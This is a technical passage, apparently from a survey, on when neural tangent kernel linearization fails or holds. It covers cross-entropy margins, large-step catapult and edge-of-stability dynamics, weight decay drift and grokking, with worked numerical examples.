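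The required width grows only with the square of ln(1/ε). For example, with γ = 0.1, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, reaching a loss of 0.01 takes a width of 8 × 10¹⁴, and reaching 0.0001 takes twice that. The width depends much more steeply on the margin, growing like 1/γ⁸, so halving γ multiplies it by 256.

The logarithm arises for the same reason as in the one-example model. At every step, each unit moves by at most η/√m times the average of 1 − p over the training set. Ji and Telgarsky show that the sum of these averages over the run, multiplied by η, is at most 4λ/γ. A loss of ε requires outputs of about ln(1/ε), and the distance travelled is proportional to ln(1/ε). For a network of fixed width m, the theorem applies down to a loss of about exp(−c√m), where the constant c depends on the margin. The kernel of the two-factor model doubles at a loss of the same form, exp(−√(3m)).

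For a sufficiently wide network, the final loss is therefore a better guide to how much the kernel has changed than the number of steps. A training run that stops at a loss of 10⁻⁶ has outputs of about 14. At that point, the kernel in the two-factor model has grown by 71% at width 100 but only 1% at width 10,000.

### Two ways to keep the approximation for all time

The approximation fails because the outputs have no finite place to stop, so it should survive if something stops them. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, proved this for wide networks with smooth activations, in either of two cases:

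- the loss includes a penalty ½β‖θ − θ0‖² on the distance from the initial weights, with β > 0;
- the target gives every class a positive probability, as label smoothing does.

In both cases, the network's logits differ from those of its linearization at initialization by at most order 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors, for all training times and all inputs in a bounded region.

With the penalty, the proof uses the Hessian of the penalized loss:

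loss Hessian = JᵀSJ + Σ (p − q)_i H_i + βI

Here S is the second derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits, and the sum runs over the logits of all the training examples.

1. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so JᵀSJ has no negative eigenvalues.
2. Each p − q lies between −1 and 1, however large the logits are, and the model Hessians H_i shrink with width. In a wide enough network, the sum is therefore too small to cancel more than half of β, and every eigenvalue of the loss Hessian is at least β/2 throughout a ball around θ0.
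3. The gradient then shrinks at least as fast as exp(−βt/2), and the whole path is no longer than 2/β times the length of the initial gradient. This length does not grow with the width, so a wide enough network stays inside the ball.

With the penalty, the network no longer fits its labels as closely as it could. In the example with a kernel value of 1, a penalty with β = 0.01 stops the output at 3.36, where the probability of the correct class is 0.966. A smaller β allows a closer fit but weakens the guarantee, because the constant in the error bound can grow as fast as 1/β³. Dividing β by ten could require a million times the width for the same guarantee.

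The penalty has to pull the weights towards θ0. Ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero, and the theorem does not cover it.

The penalized network also has an explicit description. At the end of training, its output at an input x is approximately

f(x; θ0) + (1/β) K(x, X) (q − p),

where p is the vector of final predicted probabilities on the training set X. This is the counterpart of the kernel regression formula for squared loss. One has to solve for p numerically, because it depends on the outputs that the formula produces.

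Without the penalty, the loss in the second case has its minimum at finite logits because every target probability is positive. The excess loss then decays exponentially and the path has finite length, much as under squared loss, but the constants are far worse. The proof uses exp(−L0/q) as a lower bound on every predicted probability during training, where L0 is the initial loss summed over the training set and q is the smallest target probability. For 100 examples with targets of 0.95 and 0.05 and initial outputs of 0, L0 is 69 and the bound is about 10⁻⁶⁰². The required width grows as this bound shrinks, so the theorem gives no guarantee at practical widths. In the one-example model with target 0.95, by contrast, no predicted probability falls below 0.05.

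Liu and colleagues' finding that the kernel after a softmax changes at every width is consistent with these results, because it concerns a model whose outputs are probabilities. Plenk and colleagues treat the softmax as part of the loss, so their model ends at the logits and has a linear last layer, and they apply the softmax only after linearizing. In the smoothed example, the logit rises from 0 to 2.94. Applying the softmax to the linearized logit gives the correct probability of 0.95, but linearizing the probability itself, which has slope 0.25 at the start, would predict 0.5 + 0.25 × 2.94 = 1.24.

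Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the loss does not correct an error that shifts all the logits equally. Without a penalty, this error may grow in proportion to time. The unpenalized theorem therefore compares the logits after subtracting their mean, or fixes one logit at 0.

To test the theory, Plenk and colleagues repeated the experiment with odd and even digits and changed the targets and the penalty. With one-hot labels and no penalty, the kernel diverged, as Yu and colleagues had found. With label smoothing it settled, but only after moving noticeably from its initial value. With a penalty of β = 0.01 it stayed almost constant, even at a fairly small width. This shows that the divergence comes mainly from the unbounded outputs, not from the network being narrow. On a toy problem with one input and three classes, they also reproduced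 Liu and colleagues' contrast between the kernels before and after the softmax.

### Where the weights go instead

If nothing bounds the logits, the weights grow without limit, but their direction can still converge. In a homogeneous network, the predicted class depends only on this direction. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L. ReLU networks without biases have this property, with L equal to the number of layers.

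In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) studied how the direction of the weights evolves. With labels of +1 and −1, the margin of an example is its label times the network's output, and the margin of the training set is the smallest of these. Dividing the training set's margin by ‖θ‖^L gives the normalized margin, which depends only on the direction of the weights. They proved that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases.

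Late in training, the examples with the smallest margins contribute nearly all the gradient. Each example's contribution is roughly proportional to e^(−margin), so an example with a margin of 10 has more than seven times the influence of one with a margin of 12. Training therefore keeps raising the smallest margins.

Lyu and Li also proved that any direction to which the weights converge satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. These conditions do not guarantee the largest possible normalized margin, because a deep network can have several points that satisfy them. The same direction is the exact solution of a support vector machine, which finds the linear classifier with the widest margin, when the features are the network's gradients evaluated at that direction. The kernel of these features is the counterpart of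 the final kernel under squared loss.

Under cross-entropy with one-hot labels, the linearized network's weights also grow without limit, and their direction converges to that of the classifier with the widest margin under the initial kernel. Lazy training and indefinite training of the full network both maximize a margin, but with different kernels, so they can produce different classifiers.

Lyu and Li found that the weight norm ‖θ‖ grows only like (log t)^(1/L), while the loss falls like 1/(t (log t)^(2 − 2/L)). The logarithmic factor in the loss reflects the growth of the kernel. In a homogeneous network ∇f · θ = Lf, so the gradient's norm is at least L|f|/‖θ‖. The output on each training example is at least of order ‖θ‖^L, so the kernel of that example with itself is at least of order ‖θ‖^(2L − 2), or (log t)^(2 − 2/L). The kernel therefore goes to infinity in networks of this type with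 two or more layers. Yu and colleagues leave the question open for their networks, which have biases.

When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST with a constant learning rate of 0.01, the normalized margin rose slowly and was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they increased the learning rate as the loss fell, the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ and the normalized margin reached about 0.0012.

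### Initialization scale and final loss together

A run that ends at an ordinary loss may be far from the limiting direction. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, worked out how far in a model simple enough to analyse fully, the diagonal linear network of depth D:

f(x) = Σ w_i x_i, with w_i = a_i^D − b_i^D

All the weights a_i and b_i start at the same value α, so the output starts at zero. The network can represent only linear functions of x, but its training depends on α. Training uses the exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy when the outputs are large.

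For D = 2, gradient flow keeps each product a_i b_i equal to α². This gives w_i = 2α² sinh(s_i), where s_i is the accumulated push from the data on coordinate i, in suitable units. While w_i is small compared with α², it is proportional to s_i, as in a linear model. Once w_i is much larger than α², it grows exponentially with s_i, and the coordinates with the strongest push become much larger than the others. The early behaviour leads to the separating classifier with the smallest Euclidean norm, which is the kernel solution, while the late behaviour favours sparse classifiers, which use few coordinates and have a small ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values).

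The coefficients must grow like ln(1/ε) to reach a loss of ε, so training leaves the kernel regime when ln(1/ε) becomes comparable to α². Moroshko and colleagues proved that for any depth D, this transition happens at a loss of exp(−Θ(α^D)), where Θ hides constant factors. A run that stops at a much larger loss finds the kernel solution, and one that reaches a much smaller loss approaches the classifier with the smallest ℓ1 norm. A run that stops near the transition finds a classifier between these two. The results near and far below the transition also require the same examples to stay closest to the decision boundary during this part of training.

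They measured the distances on a problem with three examples in three dimensions, using depth 2:

| Starting weights α | Stage of training | Loss needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | just leaving the kernel solution | about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰ |
| 100 | close to the ℓ1 solution | about 10^(−4,000,000) |
| 1 | close to the ℓ1 solution | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ |

Even the last of these is below 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, roughly the smallest positive number that standard double-precision arithmetic can represent. Training approached the ℓ1 solution sooner with smaller starting weights and deeper networks, but a network with very small starting weights takes a long time to move away from zero. At moderate starting scales and realistic losses, the classifiers that Moroshko and colleagues found matched neither the kernel solution nor the limiting one.

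## What happens when training passes through regions of large weights or high curvature?

Even with squared loss, large steps or a kernel that grows during training can move the weights far from θ0. "High-norm weights" can mean either weights far from θ0 or weights that are large in themselves. Distance from θ0 makes the linearization at initialization less accurate, while large weights make the network more nearly linear around its current weights.

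### Far from the start

The Hessian bound for deep networks is of order R^(3L)/√m for L hidden layers of width m at distance R from θ0, so it quickly becomes useless as R grows. With three hidden layers and R = 10, the bound is below 1 only at widths above 10¹⁸, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

Some of this growth may come from loose bounds. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022) tracks how the hidden activations enter the proof and finds the factor max(1, R/√m), raised to a power of order L. The factor stays at 1 until R reaches √m, because each random weight matrix already has a norm of order √m and moving the weights by a distance R adds at most R to it. The output's sensitivities to the hidden units change more easily, since moving the output weights alone by a distance R can raise one of them by R/√m.

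*Restricted Strong Convexity of Deep Learning Models with Smooth Activations* (Banerjee, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound of order 1/√m that holds even when every hidden weight matrix moves by nearly √m in spectral norm. The constant grows only polynomially with depth if the initial weights are small enough. But the output layer's weight vector starts with length 1 instead of the usual length of about √m. At this smaller length, the output layer supplies nearly all of the initial gradient, so the theorem covers a different kind of network from the one Liu and colleagues studied.

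### Large weights

For homogeneous networks, we can work out the effect of weight size exactly. Suppose the network is homogeneous of degree D, as a ReLU network with D layers of weights and no biases is. Compare the parameters θ with the parameters sθ:

1. By definition, f(sθ) = s^D f(θ).
2. Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives s ∇f(sθ) = s^D ∇f(θ), so the gradient at sθ is s^(D−1) times the gradient at θ.
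3. Differentiating again shows that the model Hessian at sθ is s^(D−2) times the Hessian at θ.
4. The laziness criterion κ is the residual times the Hessian norm, divided by the squared gradient norm. At a fixed residual it therefore changes by a factor of s^((D−2) − 2(D−1)) = s^(−D).

For a network with three layers of weights, doubling every weight has these effects:

| Quantity | Factor | D = 3, s = 2 |
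|---|---|---|
| Output | s^D | 8 |
| Gradient norm | s^(D−1) | 4 |
| Kernel | s^(2D−2) | 16 |
| Model Hessian norm | s^(D−2) | 2 |
| κ at a fixed residual | s^(−D) | 1/8 |
| Distance needed to change the output by 1 | s^(−(D−1)) | 1/4 |
| The same distance as a share of the weight norm | s^(−D) | 1/8 |

The last row shows why a large initialization looks lazy. The hidden units' features depend on the directions of their weights, and a network with large weights can fit its data while those directions barely turn, so its features barely change. As in the two-factor model, the gain depends on cancelling the initial output, which here grows by a factor of 8.

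The same scaling applies at every point along the training path. Chizat and colleagues remark that laziness depends only on local properties of the model, which can vary a lot over parameter space when the model is homogeneous. For f = uv and a residual of 1, κ is 0.5 at (1, 1) and 0.056 at (3, 3). Weights that have grown during training, as they do under cross-entropy, may therefore lie far outside the region where the linearization at θ0 is accurate. A new linearization at the current weights is nevertheless better than the one at θ0 was.

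Large weights also enlarge the kernel, by a factor of 16 in the table. The larger kernel only speeds up training under gradient flow, but it can make training unstable when the steps have finite size.

### The step-size limit

If the kernel K is fixed, a step of gradient descent with step size η turns the residual r into (I − ηK) r. The step multiplies the component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, so the component shrinks only if |1 − ηλ| < 1, which requires ηλ < 2.

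At ηλ = 1.9 the component changes sign at every step and loses a tenth of its size. At ηλ = 2.1 it also changes sign but grows by a tenth each step, so after 50 steps it is 117 times its original size. For every component to shrink, η has to stay below 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Doubling the weights of the three-layer network cuts this limit by a factor of 16.

A model that is linear in its parameters is always subject to this limit because its kernel cannot change. The two-factor model shows that a real network can escape the limit because its kernel can change during training.

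### The catapult

Take the two-factor model f = (1/√m) Σ u_i v_i with a target of 0, so that the residual is f itself. Its kernel is λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/m. One step of gradient descent subtracts (ηf/√m) v from u and (ηf/√m) u from v. Multiplying out gives the new output and the new kernel:

f′ = f (1 − ηλ + η²f²/m)

λ′ = λ + (ηf²/m)(ηλ − 4)

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues derived these exact equations in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020). Linearizing at initialization keeps only f′ = f(1 − ηλ0), where λ0 is the initial kernel.

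Now let m = 100, λ0 = 2 and η = 1.5, and start from f = 1. The product ηλ0 is 3, which is above the limit of 2.

| Step | Output f | Kernel λ | Output of the linearization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −1.98 | 1.985 | −2 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 1.925 | 4 |
| 3 | −5.88 | 1.692 | −8 |
| 4 | 4.47 | 0.934 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.217 | 0.155 | −32 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.152 | 64 |
| 10 | 0.060 | 0.149 | 1,024 |

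For the first two steps, the network and its linearization nearly agree, and both diverge. The loss rises 35-fold by step 3. By then f²/m is no longer negligible and the kernel starts to drop. At step 4 the kernel is below 2/η = 1.33, and from there the network's output shrinks towards the target, while the linearization keeps doubling in size.

The kernel falls because the output oscillates. Each step multiplies the vector u + v by 1 − a and the vector u − v by 1 + a, where a = ηf/√m. If f then changes sign but keeps about the same size, the next step swaps the two factors. Together, the two steps multiply each vector by roughly 1 − a², so the kernel shrinks too.

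Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult mechanism. For large widths, the model has three regimes:

- below η = 2/λ0, training is lazy;
- between 2/λ0 and 4/λ0, the loss first rises and then converges;
- above 4/λ0, the factor ηλ − 4 is positive, so the kernel grows along with the output and training diverges.

Widening the network delays the catapult but does not prevent it. The output must grow to order √m before the kernel changes appreciably, and it grows exponentially, so the delay is proportional to log m. In the example, the output roughly doubles at each step, so it takes three or four steps to reach √m at width 100 and about ten at width one million. If the number of steps stays fixed as m goes to infinity, the limiting model is linear, and it diverges. Lewkowycz and colleagues instead let the number of steps grow like log m, and the catapult still occurs in that limit.

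The weights move much farther than they do in lazy training. Their norm, √(mλ), drops from 14.1 to 3.9, so they must move at least 10 units, whereas with small steps they would have reached a solution after moving about 0.7. The kernel has to fall by an amount that does not shrink with width, so the distance grows like √m, and no ball of fixed radius around θ0 contains the path at every width.

### After the catapult

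At step 5 the output has returned to ordinary size and the kernel has nearly stopped moving. The model linearized at that point, with its kernel of 0.155, predicts an output of 0.058 at step 10, and the true value is 0.060.

Lewkowycz and colleagues trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on 512 handwritten digits and linearized it at the start of training and again after 10 steps. The version linearized after 10 steps matched the full network's accuracy for step sizes up to about 4/λ0, well into the range where the version linearized at the start was unstable.

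The new solution is flatter but less linear. The model Hessian has norm 0.1 everywhere, while the squared gradient is 13 times smaller than at the start, so κ for a residual of 1 rises from 0.05 to 0.67. This is the homogeneity scaling in reverse, since the catapult has shrunk the weights. The estimated radius of the linear region around the solution, 2σ/‖H‖, falls from 28 to 7.7. The linear description still works after step 5 because the weights move only about 0.5 further.

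The same three regimes appeared in deeper networks under squared loss. In a fully connected ReLU network on MNIST and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the top kernel eigenvalue stayed roughly constant for step sizes below 2/λ0 and dropped below 2/η for larger step sizes η. ReLU networks trained without diverging at step sizes up to about 12/λ0, three times the limit for the two-factor model, and Lewkowycz and colleagues suspect a separate mechanism. They left cross-entropy loss for later work.

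Accuracy on new images was usually best with step sizes above 2/λ0, partly because a larger step size η gives a longer total training time t = η × steps for the same number of updates. When every run had the same t and its step size was lowered at the end, the advantage disappeared for a convolutional network but remained for the residual one.

### A quadratic model is enough

In *Quadratic models for understanding catapult dynamics of neural networks*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) added the second-order Taylor term to the linear approximation of two-layer ReLU networks around θ0 and trained the resulting quadratic model. They proved that, with one training example and a step size between 2/λ0 and 4/λ0, the loss rises to at least order m(ηλ0 − 2)²/log m and then returns to order 1. The model Hessian of a quadratic model is constant, so the catapult does not depend on that Hessian changing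 during training.

With several training examples, each eigenvector of the kernel has its own step-size threshold. In one experiment, the thresholds for the top two eigenvectors were 0.37 and 0.39. A step size between them reduced only the top eigenvalue, and a larger one reduced both.

They also compared the network, its quadratic model and its linearization on image, speech and text data. Below the critical step size, all three reached nearly the same test loss. Above it, the linearization diverged, while the network and the quadratic model reached a lower test loss than with any step size below the critical one. *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets* (2023) extends the theory to other quadratic models and to two-layer homogeneous networks.

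### The edge of stability

A catapult occurs only when the kernel is too large for the step size from the beginning. More often, the kernel starts small enough and grows until it is too large. In the experiments of *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, the sharpness rose almost continually while it was below 2/η. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 with a close approximation to gradient flow, it climbed from 6.3 to a peak of 2,228. The hundredfold growth of the kernel in the model f = uv is a small-scale example. Wider networks sharpen less, as the theory of constant kernels predicts.

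Cohen and colleagues trained a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 units each on 5,000 images, using a step size of η = 0.01. Once the sharpness reached 2/η = 200, the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude. About 215 steps later the loss spiked, but training did not diverge. It entered a regime called the edge of stability, in which the sharpness settled at or just above 2/η and the loss fluctuated over short stretches but kept falling over long ones.

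A feedback loop holds the sharpness S(θ) near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Oscillation along the sharpest direction adds about ½S(θ)x² to the loss, where x is the displacement in that direction. As x flips sign from step to step, its first-order effects cancel, but x² stays positive, so on average gradient descent also moves the weights towards smaller S. Once S drops below 2/η, the oscillation dies away, this push towards smaller S ends, and the sharpness rises again. According to *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), a 2023 proof established this loop using the cubic terms of the loss's Taylor expansion.

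The sharpness can settle near 2/η after either a catapult or a slow rise. *The Road Taken* (2026) describes how it either shrinks rapidly or increases gradually in the first few hundred steps, depending on the initialization, and then hovers near that value. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that the sharpness rises only if it will stabilize above its initial value. The two-factor model at width 100 is an exception. Its kernel overshoots to 0.149 and stays there, because a model this wide hardly sharpens.

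Constant sharpness is poor evidence that the kernel has settled. Cohen and colleagues trained at the edge of stability with step size η = 2/200, then cut it to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only when it reached the new limit of 300. Lowering the step size late in training, which is routine, can therefore make the kernel start changing again.

Under cross-entropy, the two measures of curvature can move in opposite directions at the end of training. The sharpness typically drops because the loss flattens once the network classifies its examples confidently, while the top eigenvalue of the kernel continues to rise.

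### How the kernel's eigenvectors turn

The limit 2/η constrains only the largest eigenvalue, and the eigenvectors can keep turning while that eigenvalue stays near the limit. In *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025) measured how the eigenvectors turn relative to the vector of training targets, y. They tracked how much of y lies along each eigenvector, as well as the kernel–target alignment yᵀKy/(‖y‖²‖K‖_F), where ‖K‖_F is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries.

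The experiments used squared loss and full-batch gradient descent, and trained each network from the same starting weights to about the same loss at several step sizes. One network had four layers and the other was a small vision transformer. Both learned to separate about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images of two classes. In both, larger steps produced a final kernel better aligned with the targets, with more of the target vector y along the kernel's leading eigenvectors.

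Most of the gain in alignment came while the sharpness was falling. In the four-layer network, alignment rose by 0.003 to 0.007 per step in those periods. While the sharpness was rising, alignment rose by 0.0003 per step in one period and fell by 0.0014 per step in another.

Their explanation uses a linear network with two layers, for which the kernel takes a simple form:

K = c² XᵀX + v vᵀ

Here X holds the training inputs as columns, c is the size of the output weights, and v lists the values of the single effective hidden unit on the training examples. The sharpness is nearly proportional to c². Each swing around the edge has four phases:

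1. The sharpness is below 2/η and rises, and training roughly follows gradient flow.
2. The sharpness passes 2/η and continues to rise, while the error along the top eigenvector of XᵀX oscillates with growing size.
3. The error becomes large enough to push c² down, but ‖v‖² goes on growing.
4. The sharpness is below 2/η again and still falling, and the oscillation dies out.

The eigenvectors shift because ‖v‖² grows while c² shrinks in phase 3. This growth comes from a term proportional to η², which gradient flow lacks and earlier analyses usually dropped. Before and after the swing, v points almost exactly along the targets, so a larger ratio ‖v‖²/c² gives the target direction more weight in K.

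For example, suppose XᵀX has eigenvalues 10 and 1 and the target lies along the second eigenvector. The eigenvalues of K are then 10c² and c² + ‖v‖², so the target direction becomes the leading eigenvector once ‖v‖² exceeds 9c².

The proof assumes that the weights already have this single-unit structure, that only one eigenvalue crosses the limit, and that the error after a swing is no larger than before it. It also assumes inputs with a few dominant directions and a target spread evenly over all of them. Real networks need not satisfy any of these assumptions.

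A separate experiment supports the causal claim without these assumptions. Jiang and colleagues followed the central flow, a smooth differential equation that averages out the oscillations and keeps their effect as a penalty on sharpness. At three points along this path, they switched the penalty off and continued with plain gradient flow. Each time, the alignment fell below that of the penalized path.

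### Which solution?

Under squared loss, gradient descent with step size η can settle at an interpolating solution only if the top eigenvalue of the kernel there is at most 2/η. On the hyperbola uv = 1, with η = 0.5, the kernel a² + 1/a² must not exceed 4, which leaves the solutions (a, 1/a) with a between 0.52 and 1.93. The point (2, ½) also fits the data, but even a tiny disturbance would drive the weights away from it.

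Within the allowed region, the endpoint can depend delicately on the step size. Starting the two-factor model from the same weights as before, only the step size differs between these runs:

| Step size | Final kernel |
|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 1.99 |
| 1.4 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 1.6 | 0.18 |

All four runs reach an output of 0, and the linearization at each solution is accurate in a neighbourhood of that solution. The kernel at initialization, which is 2 in every run, predicts the first endpoint almost exactly but does not help predict the other three, which do not follow the order of the step sizes. To know which kernel governs the end of such a run, one has to follow the run through its unstable phase.

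## What happens after the fit, when weight decay or gradient noise keeps the weights moving?

Gradient flow on the training loss stops at an interpolating solution, because the gradient Jᵀr vanishes there. Most practical runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight in proportion to its size, whether or not the network has fitted its data. With a decay coefficient λ, gradient flow becomes

dθ/dt = −Jᵀr − λθ,

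which is the same as adding ½λ‖θ‖² to the loss. Since λ now stands for decay, a capital Λ will stand for an eigenvalue of the kernel.

In the two-factor model at width m = 10,000, the 20,000 weights form a vector of length about 141. Fitting a label that differs from the initial output by 1 moves this vector by about 0.7. Over one decay time, 1/λ, decay alone shrinks every weight to 37% of its value, which moves the vector by about 89 and reduces the kernel from 2 to 0.27. A smaller λ only lengthens the decay time, so the linearization at initialization fails in any run that lasts at least that long.

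With learning rate η and weight decay coefficient λ, the decay time is 1/(ηλ) steps, or 20,000 steps for η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005. Plenk and colleagues use a penalty that pulls the weights towards θ0 instead of zero, which avoids this decay.

### A kernel that shrinks without turning

For a network that is homogeneous of degree D, shrinking all the weights by a factor e^(−λt) shrinks the kernel by e^(−2(D−1)λt). *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L₂ regularization* (Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari, 2020) proves that weight decay has no other effect on the kernel at infinite width, assuming a conjecture about how products of the network's derivatives scale with width. All the eigenvalues therefore fall at the same rate, and the eigenvectors don't change. At t = 1/λ, the kernel is at 14% of its initial size for D = 2 and 1.8% for D = 3. A model that is exactly linear in its parameters has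 D = 1, so its kernel does not change.

A very wide network with weight decay can leave the linearization at initialization without learning new features, because its kernel shrinks but keeps its shape. Decay pulls the output towards zero at rate Dλ, and the loss gradient can counteract this only through the kernel, so this counteracting effect weakens as the kernel shrinks. In the infinite-width theory under squared loss, the network learns a component of the labels with Λ much larger than λ in a time of about 1/Λ and forgets it after a time of order 1/λ.

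Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari compared this prediction with a two-layer ReLU network of width 100,000, trained on 200 handwritten digits with λ = 0.002. The network followed the theory until after the training loss had passed its minimum. Its output later failed to fall to zero as predicted, which they attributed to finite width. They also found that, in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, the number of steps to reach the best test accuracy was proportional to 1/λ over six orders of magnitude of ηλ.

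### How long width can hold off the change

The two-factor model shows what finite width changes. With decay, the kernel K and the output f satisfy

K² = 4f²/m + e^(−4λt) (K0² − 4f0²/m)

exactly, which reduces to the earlier formula when λ = 0. The second term dies away, but the first remains as long as the network fits its label. For m = 10,000, λ = 0.0001, an initial output of 0 and a target of 1, the run goes as follows:

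| Decay times | Length of weight vector | Kernel | Kernel at infinite width | κ for a residual of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (just fitted) | 141 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 52 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.042 | 0.037 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 14.3 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 14.1 | 0.020 | 0.0001 | 0.51 |

The infinite-width theory is almost exact for the first decay time. The kernel then levels off at 2f/√m, the smallest value possible for an output of f, which it reaches only when u_i = v_i in every unit. The laziness criterion κ rises a hundredfold to about 0.5, the same as for the one-unit model f = uv at the solution (1, 1), so weight decay leaves the 10,000-unit network no lazier than a single unit.

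The two terms in the formula become equal at t = ln(m)/(4λ), which is 2.3 decay times here. At a width of 100 million it is 4.6 decay times, so the time before the change grows only logarithmically with width.

With weight decay, the output ends at 1 − λ√m when λ is below 1/√m, and at zero otherwise. At a fixed λ, the output of a sufficiently wide network therefore decays to zero and no longer fits the label, as Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari found. At a fixed width, a sufficiently small λ leaves the network close to an interpolating solution while its weights keep shrinking.

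### Drift along the solution manifold

Boursier and colleagues analysed this second case, a fixed network with λ going to zero, for general losses. Near the solution manifold, the pull −λθ has a component across the manifold and a component along it. The loss gradient balances the component across the manifold, leaving a residual of order λ. The loss is flat along the manifold, so the other component moves the weights towards solutions of smaller norm. Moving a fixed distance this way takes time of order 1/λ.

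On the hyperbola uv = 1, suppose training has reached the solution (2, ½) and λ = 0.001. The quantity u² − v² then shrinks like e^(−2λt):

| Time after the fit | Weights (u, v) | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0.5) | 4.25 |
| 500 | (1.38, 0.72) | 2.43 |
| 1,000 | (1.13, 0.88) | 2.06 |
| very long | (1, 1) | 2 |

The kernel halves while the training loss never exceeds 10⁻⁶.

They proved that as λ goes to zero, the path with decay follows the path without decay over any fixed stretch of time and reaches the same solution. Over times of order 1/λ, it then moves within the manifold by steepest descent on the weight norm. Taking λ to zero before letting training time go to infinity therefore gives the first solution reached. Reversing the order of these limits gives a solution where moving along the manifold cannot lower the norm to first order. If the descent approaches a strict local minimum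 of the norm, training with a small enough λ ends up near that minimum.

The theorem needs no particular width, architecture or starting scale, but it does make assumptions:

- The loss is smooth, with third derivatives that themselves change at a bounded rate locally. This excludes ReLU networks.
- Without decay, gradient flow stays in a bounded region. This excludes classifiers that can separate their training data perfectly.
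- The stationary points connected to the first solution form a smooth manifold of minima, and the nonzero eigenvalues of the loss Hessian stay above a positive constant all along it.

The last assumption fails at degenerate points, where J loses rank. Matrix completion, for example, fills in a partly observed matrix by writing it as a product of two factors, and its solutions form a manifold only after one removes such points.

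Their experiments still showed the two phases there and in a ReLU network. In a matrix completion problem, they trained on half the entries of a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, with λ = 0.001. The training loss was near zero by t ≈ 1, but the learned matrix had many large singular values and its unobserved entries were wrong. From about t = 100 all but three of the singular values began to decay, and by t ≈ 10,000 the network had recovered the original matrix.

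### Drift caused by noise

Gradient noise can also move the weights along the manifold. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) describes this motion by adapting a 1990 result on random processes that a strong force confines to a surface. With learning rate η, the drift takes on the order of 1/η² steps, much longer than the fit.

Under squared loss, noise from sampling the training examples can't cause this drift at an exact interpolating solution, because each example's gradient is its residual times ∇f, and every residual is zero. The drift needs noise that doesn't vanish at such a solution, such as random errors added to the labels at every step. Label noise of equal strength on every example pushes the weights towards solutions where the loss Hessian has a smaller trace. At interpolation this Hessian is JᵀJ up to a constant factor, and JᵀJ has the same trace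 as the kernel, so the drift also lowers the kernel's trace. For f = uv the trace is u² + v², the squared weight norm, so label noise and weight decay both lead to (1, 1). In deeper networks the trace and the squared weight norm differ, so label noise and weight decay can lead to different solutions.

### Grokking

The drift can change a network's predictions on new inputs long after the network fits its training data. In a dramatic version of this, called grokking, test accuracy stays low long after training accuracy reaches 100% and then rises, often abruptly. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in networks learning modular arithmetic.

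Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, reproduced grokking in a two-layer ReLU network of width 1,024, trained to predict a + b modulo 97 on 40% of all pairs. At a learning rate of 0.002 and λ = 0.0001, the network fitted its training pairs within a million steps, while its test accuracy stayed near chance. After ten million steps, or two decay times, test accuracy jumped to 100%. Larger starting weights or weaker decay delayed the jump, and decay above a small threshold eventually destroyed the fit.

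*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a network that starts out lazy first finds roughly the solution its initial kernel would give, and learns features only later. The paper tested this in a small network with inputs of dimension d and a target that is the square of one linear function of the input. Learning this target takes on the order of d² examples with the initial kernel, but on the order of d with learned features. With a sample size between these two, a lazy network can fit its training data and still predict badly on new inputs.

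The output multiplier α controlled laziness, as in the work of Chizat and colleagues. A small α removed the delay before generalization, because the network learned features from the start. A larger α lengthened the delay, and as α goes to infinity the network stays with the poor kernel solution. A second set of runs used the same inputs and network but took an eigenvector of the initial kernel as the labels. With the top eigenvector, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th the network grokked, and with the 100th it never generalized.

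None of these runs used weight decay, and the weight norm rose during training, so shrinking weights cannot be the only cause of grokking. Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. The two claims are compatible if the features in Kumar and colleagues' networks changed while a small residual remained. Gradient flow would have stopped at an exact solution, and Kumar and colleagues describe the early fit as imperfect.

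### Why the jump can be sharp

Lyu and colleagues turned the same idea into theorems for smooth homogeneous networks with weight decay. They multiply a fixed starting vector by a large factor s, make the initial output zero and let λ shrink as a power of 1/s. The argument has three steps:

1. Decay shrinks the weights to about s e^(−λt) times the fixed vector, while their direction hardly changes.
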